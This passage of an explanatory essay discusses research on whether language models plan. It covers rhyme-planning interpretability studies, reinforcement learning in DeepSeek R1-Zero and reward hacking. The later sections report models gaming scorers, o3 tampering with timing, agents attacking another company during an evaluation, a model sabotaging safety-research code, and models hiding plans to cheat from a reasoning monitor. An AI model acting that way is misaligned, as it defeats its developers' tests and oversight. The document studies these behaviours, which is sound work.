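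The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, Haiku wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a "peaceful night".

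This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme in advance. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their features missed some or because Haiku does not always plan. The evidence for search is weaker, because the interventions show how a chosen word shapes the line but not how Haiku chooses between candidates such as "rabbit" and "habit". In a network that plays Sokoban, by contrast, researchers traced how competing routes suppress one another until one is left.

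Follow-up studies on open models disagree about how common such planning is. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvises the same poem that Haiku plans. On programming problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to the opposite conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They measured the average difference in a model's activity between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another, and added it to that activity at the end of a new first line. After a line about a house that ended in "brick", Gemma2 9B normally finished the couplet with "enduring every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

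To check whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model gave a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. However, the last word of the first line was the only position where steering worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so altering the network's activity there may have much the same effect as replacing "brick" with "pain" in the prompt. If a model just looks back at "brick" whenever it needs the sound, it may not have chosen a rhyme.

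In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished information a network holds from information it uses. In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected up to 63% of the lines written by Gemma-3-27B, but almost none of those written by the other large models, which responded only to changes at the last word. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect.

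*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign that smaller models plan the rhyme at the line break. Replacing all the activity there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When Jacopin instead added a feature for a rhyming word at the line break, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

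| Model | Coming rhyme readable at the line break | Changing activity there redirects the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | In up to 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost never |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost never |
| Small open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion weights) | Not found | Almost never |

Jacopin treats the negative result as a limit on where Haiku's mechanism occurs, since the models were far smaller and the method for finding features differed. Size alone cannot explain the result, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

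Planning over a shorter distance is easier to find. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen-3 models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a", while the 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Suppressing that model's features for the planned word made "an" less likely, so the planned word was influencing the choice of article.

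The same models did much less planning in couplets. They usually wrote most of the second line, detected that it was about to end, and then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the rhyme did not make it any easier to reach. This seems to conflict with the fill-in test used by Maar and colleagues. The distance to the rhyme may explain part of the difference, because Hanna and Ameisen did find some features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night". "Sun and rain" is a similar phrase. The most plausible reading of these studies is that many models prepare the last few words of a line, and that a few select the rhyme before they begin the line.

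Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on text does little to encourage planning in language models. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during this training, it is still given the correct "an" and predicts the next word from there. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning may help more.

### Trial and error in written reasoning

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested what reinforcement learning does to a model trained only on text. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which received no worked examples of long reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering. For each problem in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the model wrote a group of answers, and DeepSeek used automatic rules to reward those that were correct and in the required format.

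The training algorithm scores each answer relative to its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one answer out of four is correct and has a reward of 1 while the others have 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer then scores 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one scores −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the others less likely.

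DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding only its results. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work, went back to earlier steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek said the model had developed these habits by itself.

When a language model searches by writing out its reasoning, anyone can read the candidates it considers and the condition it tests them against. For example, a model asked for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21 might try 4 and 6, find that their product is 24, reject them and move on to 3 and 7.

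The written comparison may not always decide the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. Haiku gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote reasoning to justify it. One could test a particular case by changing the product in the text from 24 to 21 and checking whether the model then chooses 4 and 6.

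There is good evidence that reinforcement learning did not create this kind of search from nothing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the model DeepSeek started from reflected on its answers and corrected them before any reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in answer length to a flaw in the algorithm, which spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so long wrong answers were penalized less per token than short ones.

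In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. The Qwen model, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved far more than the Llama model, which rarely did either. Llama caught up after the researchers trained it on examples of checking and backtracking, even when those examples ended in wrong answers.

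These habits most likely come from text in which people work through problems, notice mistakes and start again. Hubinger and colleagues speculated in 2019 that training a system to predict human behaviour could teach it to plan, and this case comes close to that. The base model acquired some ability to search from prediction alone. Reinforcement learning then made the model use that ability far more often, on problems that DeepSeek chose because their answers could be checked. Written reasoning is therefore the clearest case of search in a language model, although only the initial ability was unintended.

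### Models that pursue the score

A model that tries out solutions to an equation tests them against a criterion it takes from the question. This tells us little about whether the model has goals of its own that persist across tasks. Researchers have looked for clues in cases where a model can reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described several cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 searched the evaluation software for the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, returned it and interfered with the timing. METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks but only 0.7% at a more general set, probably in part because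 o3 had access to the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour was what the user intended, it answered no, so simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

The behaviour has continued. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR judged that OpenAI agents which attacked another company during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

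The score may not be these models' inner objective. Even if it were, this would be a failure of outer alignment, unlike the maze agent's, because reinforcement learning selects for the score or something like it.

The behaviour also does not establish that the model has any such objective. Suppose a programming model has to pass five tests and writes code that returns the five expected outputs instead of solving the problem. It might predict the score for each option and pick the option with the highest. It might follow a rule tuned by training, such as "if the tests are visible and the code fails, copy the expected outputs". It might be trying to satisfy the user and treat the tests as the user's definition of success. Or it might have some other goal and seek a high score only because developers retrain models that do badly. The code would be the same in all four cases. The score could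 serve as the behavioural objective in each case, but it would be the inner objective only in the first.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that two models can learn to cheat on the same tasks but behave differently elsewhere, so observing only the cheating would not distinguish them. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

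A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence of its intentions, since it sometimes states a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to detect cheating by reading such statements. When they heavily penalized the statements during training, the first model learned to cheat without stating its plan, so the absence of such statements is not evidence of good intentions.

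Changing the situation can rule out some explanations. If the programming model learns that only a hidden set of tests will count, it should stop copying the visible outputs if it predicts scores, but continue if it follows the simple rule. A more elaborate set of rules could still produce the same behavior as predicting scores. To tell these two apart, researchers would have to find the predicted score inside the network and change it, as with the courier company's delivery times.

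Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of a single rhyme backwards from the word "rabbit". A goal that affects many tasks may never produce a single word that reveals it, so Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, once researchers have found the pattern of activity that corresponds to it. They note that few studies have tried this.
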